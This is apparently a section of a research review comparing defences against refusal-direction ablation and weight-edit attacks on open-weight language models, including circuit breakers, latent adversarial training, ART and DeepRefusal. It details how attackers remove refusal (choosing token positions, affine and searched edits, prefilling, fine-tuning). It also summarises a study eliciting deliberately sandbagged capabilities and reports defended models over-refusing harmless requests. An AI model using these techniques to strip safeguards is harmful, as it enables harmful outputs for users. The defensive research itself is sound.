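Muhamed and colleagues trained their models on WildGuardMix, a different dataset from the one used for the original circuit breakers. They also applied the rerouting loss to a block of late layers, such as 19 to 31 on Mistral, instead of layers 10 and 20. Doubling the training for the models that did worst under ablation helped little. Rerouting may need different layers or data on models like Gemma-2.

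### Default settings on eight models

Brugere and colleagues trained circuit breakers on their eight models with the original code and its default settings. Mean harm is again averaged over all five attacks. Each harm cell gives the undefended model's value and then the rerouted model's, while coherence is for the rerouted model only.

| Model | Mean harm | Harm under prefilling | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
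| Mistral-7B | 0.734 → 0.011 | 0.773 → 0.010 | 0.621 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.600 → 0.151 | 0.448 → 0.117 | 0.906 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.448 → 0.167 | 0.442 → 0.157 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.311 → 0.212 | 0.090 → 0.064 | 0.998 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.465 → 0.462 | 0.289 → 0.276 | 0.995 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.283 → 0.291 | 0.090 → 0.089 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.504 → 0.517 | 0.101 → 0.098 | 0.990 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.642 → 0.656 | 0.475 → 0.475 | 0.998 |

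In the last four rows, rerouting had almost no effect. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, harm under the plain edit was 0.797 with rerouting and 0.801 without it. Prefilling is a useful test of whether the training worked, because it doesn't remove a direction and is one of the attacks circuit breakers originally stopped best. If rerouting doesn't change harm under prefilling, the training has failed, and the results under weight edits can't show what abliteration does to a working circuit breaker.

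Mistral and OLMo-2-13B have the opposite problem. Harm on Mistral was between 0.010 and 0.013 under all five attacks, but only 62% of the model's answers were coherent, so the low harm scores partly reflect incoherent output. The defended model still had a composite score of 0.583, compared with 0.251 for the undefended Mistral, which complies with most harmful requests when attacked. Zou and colleagues had rerouted an earlier release of Mistral-7B with hardly any loss on MT-Bench, so the method doesn't inevitably make a model incoherent.

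Llama-3.2-1B gave the best default result, since rerouting lowered harm under every attack and left 91% of answers coherent. But these attacks all estimated the direction at the last token of the prompt. In a further test, Brugere and colleagues let the attacker choose among the last five positions. The worst-case harm was then 0.776 for the rerouted model and 0.795 without a defence, so almost all of the protection had depended on the attacker using the last token. Arditi and colleagues' original method already included a choice of position, so this test isn't unusually demanding.

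### The tuned version on Qwen2.5-7B

Brugere and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with 100 versions of representation rerouting, varying its strength, layers, adapter size and learning rate. Two of the three top-ranked versions were still close to the undefended model. The third had a composite score of 0.763, the highest they found for any defence other than their own.

| Attack | Undefended | Tuned rerouting |
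|---|---|---|
| Plain edit | 0.801 | 0.824 |
| Affine edit | 0.576 | 0.018 |
| Several directions | 0.197 | 0.031 |
| Searched edit | 0.678 | 0.011 |
| Prefilling | 0.101 | 0.013 |

This version worked as intended under prefilling and kept 96% of its answers coherent, so it is one of the few clear cases of a circuit breaker that works before the attacker edits the weights. But plain weight orthogonalization along one difference-in-means direction removed both refusal and rerouting, and left the model slightly more harmful than the undefended one.

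The composite score doesn't show this because it averages the five attacks. If it used only the worst attack, it would be about 0.16, compared with 0.19 for the undefended model. The search for good settings also measured harm only under the affine edit and prefilling, so it could not reject a version for failing against the plain edit.

The gap between the plain edit and the affine edit is hard to explain, since both use the same estimate of the direction and differ mainly in how they remove it. Perhaps the affine edit's offset leaves enough of the signal to trigger rerouting. The result also comes from a single training run, and another might give a different result.

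Even more surprisingly, the automated search reached only 0.011, while a plain edit reached 0.824. This is probably because the search favours edits that leave few refusals, but a rerouted model can also fail to comply by producing broken text, which may contain no refusal. The search might then be unable to distinguish an edit that restores harmful answers from one that only removes phrases such as "I cannot". The same problem could have lowered the searched edit's 24.0% on Llama-3-8B, although there Muhamed and colleagues did report the trial with the highest attack success. A low score under a searched edit is therefore weaker evidence of safety for circuit breakers than for a defence that works through refusal.

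Earlier work that Brugere and colleagues cite reports that removing several directions can also break rerouted models that withstand the removal of one.

### A different edit with the same name

Muhamed and colleagues also use the name "representation rerouting" for a method other than circuit breakers. While looking for low-compute alternatives to safety training, they computed, without fine-tuning the model, a small update to the matrices that write to the residual stream. The update was designed to send harmful activations towards random targets. Ablation succeeded on 86% of requests to the edited Llama-3, compared with 1.1% for the trained circuit breaker.

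They attribute the failure to harmful and harmless activations remaining linearly separable, which meant a fresh estimate still found a direction that removed refusal. They group the edit with others that amount to applying one fixed linear map to the residual stream. Such a map can move or stretch the refusal direction, but the attacker's estimate moves with it. Trained rerouting changes 21 layers together, with non-linear steps between them. It can respond to harmful text much more selectively, so the 86% figure is very weak evidence about circuit breakers.

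### Rerouting against fixed edits of a locked capability

Some evidence favouring rerouting comes from research on sandbagging rather than refusal. A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) trained models to answer multiple-choice questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the correct answers without the password.

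Reference-grafting finds the direction v between the average activations of the locked and unlocked states, then sets the component along v to t, its average in the unlocked state. This is the same operation as the affine correction to ablation, with a different reference value. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, reference-grafting recovered 94 to 101% of the accuracy that the lock had suppressed.

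The choice of t can decide whether such an edit works. In one small Qwen model, the component averaged −28 in the locked state and 68 in the unlocked one. As Le and colleagues raised the component, accuracy stayed low until roughly 31, about 61% of the way between those averages, and then jumped. Plain ablation sets the component to 0, below this threshold, and recovered only 26% of the lost accuracy. An ablation test, including one on circuit breakers, can therefore fail because zero is the wrong value, even if the direction matters.

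Grafting failed when Le and colleagues added representation rerouting to a password-locked model. They could make the activations resemble those of the unlocked model, but the model still didn't produce coherent answers. None of the other fixed maps they tried worked either. They explain that rerouting acts again on every forward pass, so layers after the edit disrupt the activations the edit has just repaired.

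The same explanation may not mean that a circuit breaker resists abliteration, even though weight orthogonalization is also a fixed linear edit. An attacker who wants harmful answers may not need to repair disrupted activations. Removing the signal that triggers the disruption could be enough, because the later layers would then have nothing to respond to. Grafting also normally changes only a few selected layers, whereas the repeated ablation on Llama-3-8B removed directions at every layer and computed new ones after each round.

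The grafting result is good evidence that a fixed edit can't easily undo rerouting once it has started. The results on Llama-3-8B and the tuned Qwen2.5-7B suggest that an attacker can sometimes keep it from starting. A direct test would be to measure the cosine between original and rerouted activations on harmful text, as Zou and colleagues did, before and after a successful ablation. If the cosine returned to near 1, the ablation would have removed the trigger for rerouting. If it stayed near 0 while the model gave useful harmful answers, the model would be producing them from the disrupted activations, and the rationale for circuit breakers would be wrong.

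## Latent adversarial training and the concentration of refusal

Like ReFAT, latent adversarial training (LAT) fine-tunes a model to behave well despite disturbances to its activations. ReFAT computes the disturbance from average activations, whereas LAT searches for a damaging one. Because this search can push activations in any direction, LAT might spread refusal over many directions, leaving an attacker no single direction worth removing.

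A small study of Llama 2 found instead that LAT concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in two directions, and that ablating the refusal direction estimated from the LAT model was unusually effective. In some later tests, LAT models still scored low on harm under ablation, but several of those models also refused many harmless requests.

### How LAT finds its perturbations

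Let h be a model's activations at one layer, and let δ be a vector added to them. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) trained models to minimize

max L(h + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the loss on the desired answer y and ε is a limit on the length of δ. The search repeatedly moves δ a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and shortens it whenever it exceeds the limit. With a limit of 2, for example, it would scale δ = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, back to (1.2, 1.6, 0). Training then updates the weights to lower the loss under the δ it found, and a new search begins on the next examples.

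This version is untargeted because the search only makes the desired answer less likely. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a targeted version, which looks for the δ that makes a particular harmful answer most likely. It perturbs several layers at once, each with its own limit, but only at the prompt's token positions.

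One experiment on Llama-3-8B combined targeted LAT with refusal training and perturbations of the token embeddings. Prefilling succeeded on 48.8% of requests to the original model, 13.5% after refusal training alone, and 6.8% after the combined training. The corresponding rates for GCG were 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.9%, so refusal training accounted for most of the improvement on both attacks.

In principle, the search could find the perturbation that ReFAT uses, since removing the refusal direction is one way to make a harmful answer more likely. But the size limit may rule it out. Brugere and colleagues used a limit of 6 at each perturbed layer. In the last layers of Llama-3, the component along the refusal direction spans 20 units or more, so removing it must change some activations by at least 10. The limit is less strict than it looks, though, because perturbations at successive layers can add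 up. Ablation also acts on the answer's tokens, which the targeted version does not perturb.

Casper and colleagues perturb activations to prepare a model for unfamiliar inputs, and they say they are not defending against an attacker with access to the activations. Weakness against a weight edit would therefore not contradict their claims.

### Two directions in Llama 2

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat. The first was the released model, with its original supervised safety fine-tuning. They trained the second with embedding-space adversarial training, which perturbs the token embeddings, and the third with untargeted LAT at the fourth layer.

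They paired 100 harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones and, within each pair, subtracted the harmless prompt's activations from the harmful prompt's. They then applied singular value decomposition to the differences. This method finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the differences' total squared length lies along each. For example, the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1) have a total squared length of 34. The first direction, (1, 0), accounts for 32 of this, or 94%, and the second, (0, 1), for the other 6%.

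| Version of Llama-2-7B-chat | First component (%) | Second component (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 49.4 | 4.8 | 54.2 |
| Embedding-space training | 43.8 | 4.8 | 48.6 |
| LAT | 54 | 20 | 74 |

Abbas and colleagues expected LAT to disperse refusal but concluded that it did the opposite. But most of the increase in concentration came from the second component, whose share quadrupled, while the first component's share rose by only about 5 points. LAT made the differences more two-dimensional, which doesn't obviously help an attacker who removes one direction.

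The decomposition also measures every other difference between the two sets of prompts, including subject matter. For example, one harmful prompt asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, and one harmless prompt asked for tips on staying healthy. The ablation results are therefore more direct evidence about refusal.

### Ablating one model with another's direction

For each version, Abbas and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction at layer 14 and ablated it at all layers and token positions. They also tested directions from one version on the others. The table gives the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each version still refused, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

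| Version attacked | Its own direction | Released model's direction | LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Embedding-space training | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| LAT | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

The LAT model's direction removed more refusal from every version than any other direction tried on it (last column). On the released model, it roughly halved the refusals that remained after ablating the model's own direction.

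Abbas and colleagues also say that LAT made the model more vulnerable to its own direction than the released model was to its own. The evidence for this is weak because the 95% confidence intervals for the two rates (16.9% and 20.4%) overlap. When the same direction was used on all three models, the LAT version refused the most. LAT seems to have made the model slightly harder to attack with a given direction but also to have given the attacker a better one.

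It's unclear why that direction is better, but random variation between prompts is probably too small to explain it. If the first component is close to the average difference, about half of the squared length in the released model is variation around that average. Averaging 100 pairs reduces that variation to about 0.5% of the original squared length, so the estimate would have a cosine of about 0.995 with the average over unlimited prompts.

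A more likely explanation is that, after LAT, the average difference contains less that is unrelated to refusal. Suppose the average difference has a component of 3 along the true refusal direction and 2 along a perpendicular subject-matter direction. Ablating it would leave 31% of the refusal signal. If LAT halved the subject-matter component to 1, ablation would leave only 10%. Cosines between the three directions would help test this, but Abbas and colleagues don't report them.

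The study is good evidence that LAT can produce a more effective direction to ablate, because the effect was large and appeared on all three versions. But all three come from one model, with only one trained copy per method. The confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. The released model had no extra fine-tuning, so embedding-space training is the better comparison for isolating the effect of perturbing a deeper layer. Abbas and colleagues did not test weight edits or report how often each version refused before ablation.

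### Low attack success and over-refusal

Muhamed and colleagues tested a publicly released LAT version of Llama-3-8B. One round of ablation succeeded on 6.8% of harmful requests, but the weight edit found by search succeeded on 82.3%, close to the undefended model's 88.7%. Before any attack, the LAT model complied with only 20.8% of harmless XSTest prompts.

They also trained LAT on five other models. Each cell gives the undefended result, then the LAT result. The first two measures are from before the attack.

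| Model | XSTest compliance (%) | MT-Bench | ASR under ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 94.8 → 0.0 | 6.78 → 2.35 | 90.7 → 0.0 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 98.0 → 0.4 | 7.92 → 1.00 | 84.9 → 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B (released) | 94.8 → 20.8 | 7.89 → 7.52 | 85.1 → 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4 → 51.2 | 8.35 → 8.40 | 66.5 → 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.0 → 63.6 | 7.51 → 7.64 | 86.3 → 4.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 96.8 → 84.4 | 7.78 → 7.67 | 87.0 → 59.2 |

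The LAT versions of Qwen3 and Yi were useless even before any attack. GLM-4 kept most of its compliance with harmless requests, but ablation worked on it more than half the time. LAT's best results were on Gemma-2 and Mistral, because they answered ordinary questions well and at least half of the XSTest prompts. Muhamed and colleagues don't report results of the searched edit for the LAT versions of these five models, or of repeated re-estimation for any LAT model.

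Over-refusal can keep attack success low even if refusal depends on a single direction. Suppose a harmful prompt produces a refusal signal of 10. The original model refuses when the signal exceeds 5, while an overcautious one refuses when it exceeds 1. If the attacker's estimate of the direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true one, ablation leaves 19% of the signal, or 1.9. The original model then complies, but the overcautious one still refuses. A more accurate or stronger edit could bring the signal below 1, which would fit the 82.3% on Llama-3.

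If a model refuses everything and its refusal signal is equally strong on harmful and harmless prompts, subtracting one average activation from the other cancels the signal, so the attacker's estimated direction contains no refusal. This may have happened on Llama-3.2-1B, where Brugere and colleagues found that the LAT model refused every harmless request after a weight edit.

Refusal can therefore be concentrated even when measured harm is low. The decomposition measures where harmful and harmless prompts differ, but attack success also depends on how readily the model refuses and how accurately the attacker estimates the refusal direction.

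The original tests of targeted LAT showed little over-refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their Llama-3 model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, which GPT-4 had written to resemble the harmful ones in style. Muhamed and colleagues may have tested the same model, since Sheshadri's group had released its Llama-3 checkpoints. If so, the harmless requests in the original test were too easy to reveal the model's over-refusal.

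### Weight edits on eight models

Brugere and colleagues used the original code to train their eight models with targeted LAT. The table below lists harm scores for the undefended model first and then for the LAT version. The last column is for the LAT version before any attack.

| Model | Plain edit | Affine edit | Searched edit | Harmless requests not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.452 → 0.003 | 0.793 → 0.003 | 0.832 → 0.003 | 13 |
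| Gemma-2-2B | 0.121 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.011 | 0.847 → 0.351 | 59 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.097 → 0.565 | 0.100 → 0.013 | 0.840 → 0.165 | 84 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.320 → 0.206 | 0.425 → 0.042 | 0.806 → 0.751 | 88 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.484 → 0.282 | 0.238 → 0.013 | 0.563 → 0.621 | 88 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.647 → 0.813 | 0.749 → 0.007 | 0.928 → 0.450 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.801 → 0.608 | 0.576 → 0.109 | 0.847 → 0.862 | 92 |
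| Mistral-7B | 0.720 → 0.713 | 0.628 → 0.144 | 0.893 → 0.845 | 94 |
| Average | 0.455 → 0.436 | 0.462 → 0.043 | 0.820 → 0.506 | 76 |

LAT hardly changed average harm under the plain edit, and the small improvement comes from Llama-3.2-1B, which refused nearly everything. Without that model, the average rises from 0.456 to 0.498. LAT reduced harm from the searched edit, but on Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B the plain edit did more harm than the searched one. If the attacker picks the most harmful edit for each model, average harm is about 0.60 with LAT and 0.82 without it.

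The affine edit did about as much harm as the plain edit on undefended models, but only a tenth as much on LAT models. An evaluator who ran only the affine edit would have concluded that LAT nearly solves the problem. The affine edit's offset may not explain the difference, because the two edits also estimate the direction at different points in a layer. Tests on Llama-3-8B show the opposite pattern. An ablation that restored the harmless average succeeded on 45.0% of requests to a released LAT model in ReFAT's original test, while plain ablation succeeded on only 6.8% in the later one.

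Training was also unstable. On Gemma-2-2B, the composite score averaged 0.359 with a standard error of 0.184 over three training seeds, and Brugere and colleagues report that some seeds made LAT models refuse almost everything. Their batch size of 2, compared with 16 for Muhamed and colleagues, may have contributed. They also list the same perturbed layers for every model, up to layer 30, although Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers. That model's extreme over-refusal may therefore be weak evidence about LAT with suitable settings. The instability is another reason not to generalize from the single LAT model that Abbas and colleagues trained.

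The best support for their finding comes from Phi-4, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-14B, where LAT made the plain edit more harmful but reduced harm under prefilling to 0.003 or less. ReFAT also made the plain edit more harmful on several models, but it raised harm under prefilling. The three LAT models refused more reliably until the attacker removed one direction, and then complied more than the undefended models did. This is consistent with LAT making the refusal direction easier to estimate accurately. One could test that explanation by ablating each undefended model with the direction from its LAT version, as Abbas and colleagues did on Llama 2.

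## Training against the edited weights

ReFAT and LAT disturb a model's activations during training, but an attacker who abliterates a model changes its weights. Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) instead applies the attacker's weight edit to one layer during training, then trains the weights so that the edited model is unlikely to produce harmful text. DeepRefusal still ablates activations, but at random layers and token positions.

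In its developers' tests, ART roughly halved the success of weight edits on one small model but did not protect a larger one against harmful fine-tuning. An independent evaluation found that ART lowered harm on average but made the plain edit more harmful on five of eight models. DeepRefusal cut the success of ablation to almost zero on two models, but its developers did not test searched weight edits.

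### How ART works

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) proposes ART after testing weight edits on two defences against harmful fine-tuning. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, and SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. On Llama-3.1-8B, weight edits succeeded on 97% of HarmBench requests with no defence and 93% with SEAM. For TAR, the paper gives 33% in one table and 77% in another for what it describes as the same attack.

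ART trains on pairs of harmful and safe texts, y⁻ and y⁺. Each step goes as follows:

1. Compute a difference-in-means direction at every layer from the harmful and safe texts.
2. Edit one layer at a time, projecting out its direction from the two matrices that write to the residual stream, and measure how likely the edited model finds the harmful text.
3. Keep the edit that makes the harmful text most likely.
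4. Update the original weights so that the edited model finds the harmful text less likely and the unedited model finds the safe text more likely.

Trying every layer is slow, so Kuo and colleagues chose the layer afresh only every 10 steps.

The measure of likelihood is cross-entropy (CE), the average negative log-probability per token, which is lower for likelier text. Suppose the harmful text has a cross-entropy of 3.0 in the unedited model, and 2.8, 2.1 and 2.6 after edits to three different layers. ART picks the second layer, where the drop is largest. It then minimizes

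L = −log(CE_edited(y⁻) + ε) + 2 CE(y⁺)

where ε is a small constant. Raising the edited model's cross-entropy on harmful text from 2 to 4 lowers the typical probability of each token from about 0.14 to 0.02, and lowers the first term by log 2, or 0.69. Going from 4 to 8 lowers it by only the same amount again. The logarithm therefore weakens the incentive to keep making harmful text less likely, which helps stop this term from overwhelming the other one.

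ART also updates the weights with an approximate gradient. Suppose the edit turns a matrix W into W′ = PW, where P = I − rrᵀ, and G is the gradient for W′. The exact gradient for W is PG, but ART applies G. The difference, rrᵀG, changes only what the layer writes along r, which the same edit would delete. That part of the update therefore doesn't help defend against the edit, and it may reinforce the model's ordinary refusal direction.

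It's unclear how much ART trains the unedited model to refuse. Kuo and colleagues define y⁺ as a safe refusal, but they also write that ART leaves out alignment data because that data increased refusals of harmless prompts. Either way, the loss doesn't require the edited model to refuse.

### ART compared with ReFAT

| | ReFAT | ART |
|---|---|---|
| What training disturbs | Activations on harmful requests | Weights |
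| Where | Roughly the last three-quarters of the layers together | The one layer where the edit does most damage |
| What the disturbed model learns | To refuse | To make harmful text unlikely |

Ablating one fixed direction everywhere in the activations gives the same outputs as removing it from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. Training that fully simulated either method would also compute the same gradients.

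How much of the signal the disturbance removes matters more. Suppose four layers each write 1 unit along the refusal direction. Ablation after the last of them leaves 0 units, while a full-strength edit to one layer leaves 3. ART's simulated edit is therefore milder than both ReFAT's ablation and the standard edit, which covers every layer. Kuo and colleagues also edited one layer at a time when they attacked the trained models, so their test doesn't show how ART handles the standard edit.

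The two methods also have different training targets. Yu and colleagues train the ablated model to refuse, whereas an edited model that outputs nonsense satisfies ART's loss just as well. A low attack success rate under ART may therefore come from nonsense rather than refusals. Kuo and colleagues measured general ability after weight edits on the undefended, SEAM and TAR models, but did not report it for ART.

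### ART's original results

Kuo and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B with ART for 200 steps on Anthropic HH, a dataset of conversations with preferred and rejected answers. They then attacked it with requests from BeaverTails, and also tried adding ART to models already trained with SEAM or TAR.

| ASR on Gemma-3-1B (%) | No attack | Prefilling | Weight edits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6 | 20 | 93 | 96 |
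| ART | 0 | 5 | 49 | 67 |
| SEAM | 7 | 16 | 80 | 76 |
| SEAM and ART | 0 | 2 | 64 | 68 |
| TAR | 5 | 4 | 76 | 66 |
| TAR and ART | 0 | 1 | 55 | 56 |

ART lowered the success of weight edits in all three cases, but worked best against them when used alone. Adding prefilling to the weight edits raised attack success by 18 points on the ART model and by only 3 on the undefended model, where it was already high. Some of the edited ART model's remaining protection therefore seems to depend on how it begins an answer.

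ART raised the refusal rate on ordinary Alpaca instructions from 0% to 11%. This is a serious drawback, because these instructions don't resemble harmful requests. On the TAR model, however, ART lowered the rate from 13.5% to 5%.

On Llama-3.1-8B, Kuo and colleagues trained ART for 1,000 steps and also tested fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful and harmless data.

| ASR on Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Harmful fine-tuning | Weight edits |
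|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

ART prepares the model only for the removal of a direction, so it isn't surprising that it failed to stop fine-tuning, which can change the weights in any way that makes harmful answers more likely. Brugere and colleagues found the same on Llama-3.2-1B, where none of their weight edits brought harm above 0.049 on the ART version, but 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning brought it to 0.762, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model. ART is therefore little use against an attacker who can run even a short fine-tuning job.

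The Llama and Gemma results are hard to compare because Kuo and colleagues used different judges. In their first experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, which used the same judge as the Gemma test, weight edits succeeded on 85% of BeaverTails requests without a defence and 26% with TAR. In the second, which used a different judge, the figures were 99% and 83%. The choice of judge and prompts may account for much of the difference between the two experiments, so ART's 65% on Llama doesn't necessarily mean it worked less well there than on Gemma.

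### Counting success over many edits

Most attack success rates for weight edits are measured on one edited model. Kuo and colleagues instead edited each layer separately at three strengths, producing 96 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They counted a request as a successful attack if any version answered it harmfully.

Counting a request as a success if any of the 96 versions of the model answers it is a strict test of a defence. If each version had an independent 1% chance of answering a request, at least one would answer it 62% of the time. The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe answers, 38% of requests would count as successes even if every answer were safe.

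For SEAM on Llama-3.1-8B, the number of edits counted mattered much more on HarmBench than on AdvBench. On HarmBench, the edit that did best on separate validation prompts succeeded on 8% of requests, while the best five together succeeded on 90% and all 96 on 93%. On AdvBench, the single best edit succeeded on 84% and the full set on 96%.

Kuo and colleagues don't report results for smaller sets of edits against ART, so the 49% on Gemma could mean that one edited model answers nearly half of the requests, or that many edited models each answer a few. An attacker could keep several edited copies and choose among their answers, but would need more compute and some ability to recognize a good answer.

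*Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes a different open-weight defence, cites a remaining attack success rate of 49 to 68% as a limitation of ART. The 68% figure matches the result for the Gemma model with both SEAM and ART under weight edits combined with prefilling.

### ART in the eight-model evaluation

Brugere and colleagues tested ART on its own, with edits to all layers. Each cell gives the harm score for the undefended model, then for the ART version.

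| Model | Mean over five attacks | Plain edit | Searched edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.600 → 0.041 | 0.452 → 0.027 | 0.832 → 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.465 → 0.332 | 0.320 → 0.383 | 0.806 → 0.421 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.283 → 0.204 | 0.121 → 0.180 | 0.847 → 0.461 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.734 → 0.313 | 0.720 → 0.240 | 0.893 → 0.497 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.504 → 0.351 | 0.801 → 0.160 | 0.847 → 0.598 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.448 → 0.519 | 0.484 → 0.605 | 0.563 → 0.554 |
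| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.311 → 0.444 | 0.097 → 0.518 | 0.840 → 0.033 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.642 → 0.614 | 0.647 → 0.831 | 0.928 → 0.370 |
| Average | 0.499 → 0.352 | 0.455 → 0.368 | 0.820 → 0.371 |

On average, ART did better than both ReFAT and no defence. If the attacker picks the most harmful of the five attacks for each model, average harm is 0.52 with ART, 0.76 with ReFAT and 0.82 without a defence. But ART made the plain edit more harmful on five models, including the three largest, and raised mean harm on OLMo-2-13B and Phi-4.

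About three-fifths of the average improvement comes from the searched edit, and some of that share may reflect a weakness in the search. On Phi-4, the plain edit reached 0.518 but the searched edit reached only 0.033. Evasive answers like those of the ART version of Llama-3.2-1B could distort the search, much as broken text could with circuit breakers. But Brugere and colleagues counted evasive answers to harmful prompts only on Llama-3.2-1B, not on Phi-4.

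Harm was low on Llama-3.2-1B, but only 67% of the ART model's answers addressed the question, compared with 99% for the undefended model. When Brugere and colleagues followed up on the evasive answers, the model repeated the same answer word for word in 159 of 163 cases. It may have learned to respond this way from its training data, Anthropic HH, which contains many clarifying questions.

The model could still give harmful answers after a different edit. When the attacker could choose among the last five token positions, the worst-case harm was 0.538, which was lower than for the undefended model but about eleven times the 0.049 reached with only the last position.

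The poor results on larger models may not apply to ART as Kuo and colleagues designed it. Brugere and colleagues had to rebuild it, and they raised its learning rate only on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, not on any of the three largest models. Too little training could explain why ART didn't help those models, but not why the plain edit became five times as harmful on Phi-4. ReFAT had a similar effect on Phi-4 with different training data, so fine-tuning may have weakened that model's original refusal training.

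Better settings improved ART on Qwen2.5-7B. A search over 100 versions produced one with a composite score of 0.730, compared with 0.503 for the undefended model. Its harm score fell to 0.038 under the plain edit but was still 0.446 under the edit that removes several directions. In another version, harm stayed below 0.19 under all four weight edits but reached 0.677 under prefilling.

### How DeepRefusal works

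DeepRefusal, the extension of ReFAT introduced in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, simulates damage to refusal more broadly than ART does. Its developers select one refusal direction r on the original model, using the procedure of Arditi and colleagues, and keep it fixed during training. They then fine-tune the model with

h′ = h − QM r(r·h)

where Q is 1 with probability p for each layer and otherwise 0, and M is 1 with probability p for each token position within that layer. At their preferred p = 0.5, each position loses its component along r in a quarter of the layers on average. Training draws Q and M separately for the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. In a 32-layer model, it therefore clears the refusal component from the residual stream about eight times per token, and the layers in between can write it back.

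At p = 1, this ablates one fixed direction at every layer and position, which is almost the same as the full weight edit. DeepRefusal can therefore simulate that edit more closely than ART can, even though it never changes the weights directly.

DeepRefusal's loss, as printed, ablates the refusal direction on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, whereas ReFAT ablates it only on harmful ones. This should make it harder for the model to treat the missing direction as a sign of a harmful request. A ReFAT model may have learned to do that, which could partly explain why it answered ordinary questions so badly under ablation. DeepRefusal also trains the model to refuse after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, to protect against prefilling. Training used 2,000 harmful examples, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 prompts chosen to limit over-refusal, and took about 45 minutes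 on one data-centre GPU.

### DeepRefusal under ablation

The developers attacked each model with the original model's refusal direction, then with a direction re-estimated on the defended model. Each cell gives the two attack success rates in that order.

| ASR under ablation (%) | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 92.5 | 90.4 | 78.9 |
| Refusal training | 70.8 → 83.5 | 20.7 → 73.3 | 75.6 → 77.5 |
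| Refusal training with harmful openings | 76.6 → 77.7 | 16.3 → 80.6 | 76.6 → 77.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 48.0 → 1.2 | 7.9 → 66.0 | 27.8 → 39.5 |
| LAT | 87.5 → 91.0 | – | – |
| DeepRefusal | 0.4 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 36.9 | 1.3 → 0.0 |

Refusal training with harmful openings uses the same data as DeepRefusal but no ablation. On Llama-3 it left attack success at 77.7%, so ablation during training accounts for nearly all of DeepRefusal's advantage. The harmful openings mainly protect against prefilling. When DeepRefusal was trained without them, prefilling succeeded on 83.7% of requests, compared with 0.4% for the full method, while the success rate of ablation attacks remained at 0.0%.

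An evaluator has to re-estimate the direction, as the Llama-2 results show. Against DeepRefusal, the attack succeeded on 0.0% of requests with the old direction but 36.9% with the new one. Part of the model's refusal had evidently moved to a direction that the attacker could find. The attack also succeeded on 0.0% of requests on Mistral-7B, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the developers tested that model only with a direction taken from another version of it.

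The circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 showed the reverse pattern, in which the direction estimated from the model itself hardly worked, while the original model's direction succeeded on 48.0% of requests. This supports the idea that representation rerouting distorts the attacker's first estimate, but the model still uses much of the old refusal direction. Since the original Llama-3 weights are public, an attacker can easily try both directions.

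The 91.0% for LAT also conflicts with the 6.8% that Muhamed and colleagues measured on a LAT version of Llama-3-8B. They ablated a separate direction at each layer, and a single selected direction may have been more effective. The two LAT models may also differ, since the one with the 91.0% result refused 28.5% of harmless test prompts, while Muhamed and colleagues' model failed to comply with 79% of a different set.

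DeepRefusal also resisted ablation with other kinds of direction on Llama-3. Ablating each of two directions found by the methods of Wollschläger and colleagues succeeded on 90.6% and 46.8% of requests to the original model, but on none after training. Ablating a direction from a linear classifier succeeded on 66.9% before training and 1.3% after. These results make it less likely that training merely prevented the difference-in-means estimate from capturing refusal, but each attack removed only one kind of direction.

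### How much ablation the training needs

The protection depends heavily on p. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, with harmful openings in the training data throughout.

| p | ASR under ablation (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
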